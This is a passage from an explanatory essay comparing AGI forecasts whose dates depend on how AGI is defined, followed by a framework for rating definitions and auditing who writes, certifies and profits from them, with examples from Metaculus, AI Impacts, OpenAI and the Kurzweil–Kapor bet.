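AI Impacts put the questions to different groups of respondents in the same survey, so differences between the groups are unlikely to explain much of the gap. The gap is the clearest evidence here that a forecast for AGI depends on the wording of the condition, even when the two conditions are nearly equivalent.

### How far the date moves

| Forecast | When people made it | Condition | Median date |
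|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Second half of 2026 | Four tests, including a Turing test | September 2027 |
| Metaculus, first general AI | Second half of 2026 | Four harder tests, including robotics | November 2030 |
| AI Impacts, high-level machine intelligence | Late 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Spring 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
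| AI Impacts, full automation of labour | Late 2023 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | 2116 |

The first and last dates are 89 years apart, but the definitions can't account for the whole gap, because the forecasts also come from different people and different times. Metaculus is open to anyone, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at major AI conferences, and the institute chose its panel. Researchers who answered in late 2023 hadn't seen the models of 2025 and 2026, and might well give earlier dates now.

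The institute's figure is also conditional on most panelists agreeing before 2100. If there is an 80% chance of that, and half of the 80% falls before 2050, the overall chance of agreement by 2050 is about 40%, so the date with an overall chance of 50% must be later. This calculation is approximate because the median answers to two questions may not be consistent with each other as one person's answers would be. The Metaculus question has no such condition, and people can place part of their forecast after 2200.

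Comparisons within one source are safer. In the latest Metaculus reading, the median date for the harder tests is about three years later than for the easier ones, and in October 2025 the gap was more than five and a half years. In the AI Impacts survey, asking about occupations instead of tasks delays the date by 69 years. By contrast, the experts and superforecasters on the institute's panel, who answered the same question, differ by only three years. Readers therefore learn very little from a headline such as "experts expect AGI by 2047" unless they know which event the experts were forecasting.

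A researcher could measure the effect of definitions properly by asking one group of forecasters to date all five conditions at the same time, in random order. Disagreements about the speed of progress would then affect every date, and any remaining differences between the dates would come from the conditions.

### When the claimant chooses the test

The conditions also differ in who wrote them, who decides whether a system has met them, and who gains from the answer. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* proposes a procedure for examining this alongside the content of a definition. A definition gets a rating of low, partial or high on each of five points:

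1. whether it can become a test whose result competent people would agree on
2. whether it requires breadth across areas chosen in advance, or success in conditions the system wasn't prepared for
3. whether it says if the system must set its own goals
4. whether it specifies the standard, such as which humans the system has to match
5. whether results keep their meaning when someone revises the rules

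A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who profits from a verdict, who certifies success, whether outsiders can check or appeal the verdict, and who may change the rules. The audit has no total score, so a precise definition can't make up for a judge who has a stake in the verdict.

Hendrycks and colleagues' battery rates "high" on testability, breadth and standard of comparison, and "partial" on the other two criteria. The definition in OpenAI's charter rates "partial" on all five. The popular idea that AGI is whatever beats people at many mental tasks rates lowest, with "partial" on testability and "low" on the other four, largely because the person making the claim can choose the tasks after seeing the results.

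Suppose a model has an even chance of beating the average adult on each of 40 tests. It will win about 20. If its developer publishes only those 20 results, the model appears to beat people at everything, even though every published result is true. The framework rightly treats a developer's control over which results to publish as a risk, not as proof that the results are false. The remedy is for the developer to name the tests before running them or let someone else choose. ARC Prize, for example, published Astra's 62.7% on its Standard harness beside the 99.9%, whereas a company could have mentioned only the higher figure.

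The framework's own evidence is thin. One person selected the definitions, rated them and applied them to a claim he wrote to summarise what others say. The low-rated popular idea is also his reconstruction, not a published definition, so its poor ratings partly reflect how he wrote it. Chen and colleagues' argument, which at least sets out levels of evidence, might do better. He acknowledges that independent raters would need to repeat the ratings before the method could be called validated.

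Some of the framework's results are also dated. One is that Chollet's definition doesn't support the claim that AGI has arrived, a question the framework itself leaves open. The evidence for that result was that the best entry in a 2025 competition solved only 24% of the private puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the second version of his test. Metaculus forecasters now expect the best score on that version before 2027 to be about 96.5%. This isn't a flaw in the procedure, which ties each result to the evidence available at the time, but anyone who quotes a result has to check its date.

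The framework is also based on the assumption that definitions are meant to settle public disputes, and it includes the caveat that other purposes would call for different priorities. A regulator who wants an early warning, for example, should prefer a condition that is sometimes met too early. Independence also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Three disinterested judges who knew nothing about language models could apply the rules of Kurzweil's bet correctly and still learn little about what the machine can do.

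Even so, the audit's questions help reveal weaknesses that a list of criteria can hide. Kurzweil and Kapor do well on them because they fixed the general rules decades before any machine had a chance and gave each side a place on the committee. The 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft had an independent certifier, but the two companies wrote the terms and could rewrite them, as they soon did. Metaculus's original wording for weakly general AI has precise tests and a procedure for disputes, but it also allows a credible statement from the developers to settle the matter, even though they have the most to gain from a positive result.
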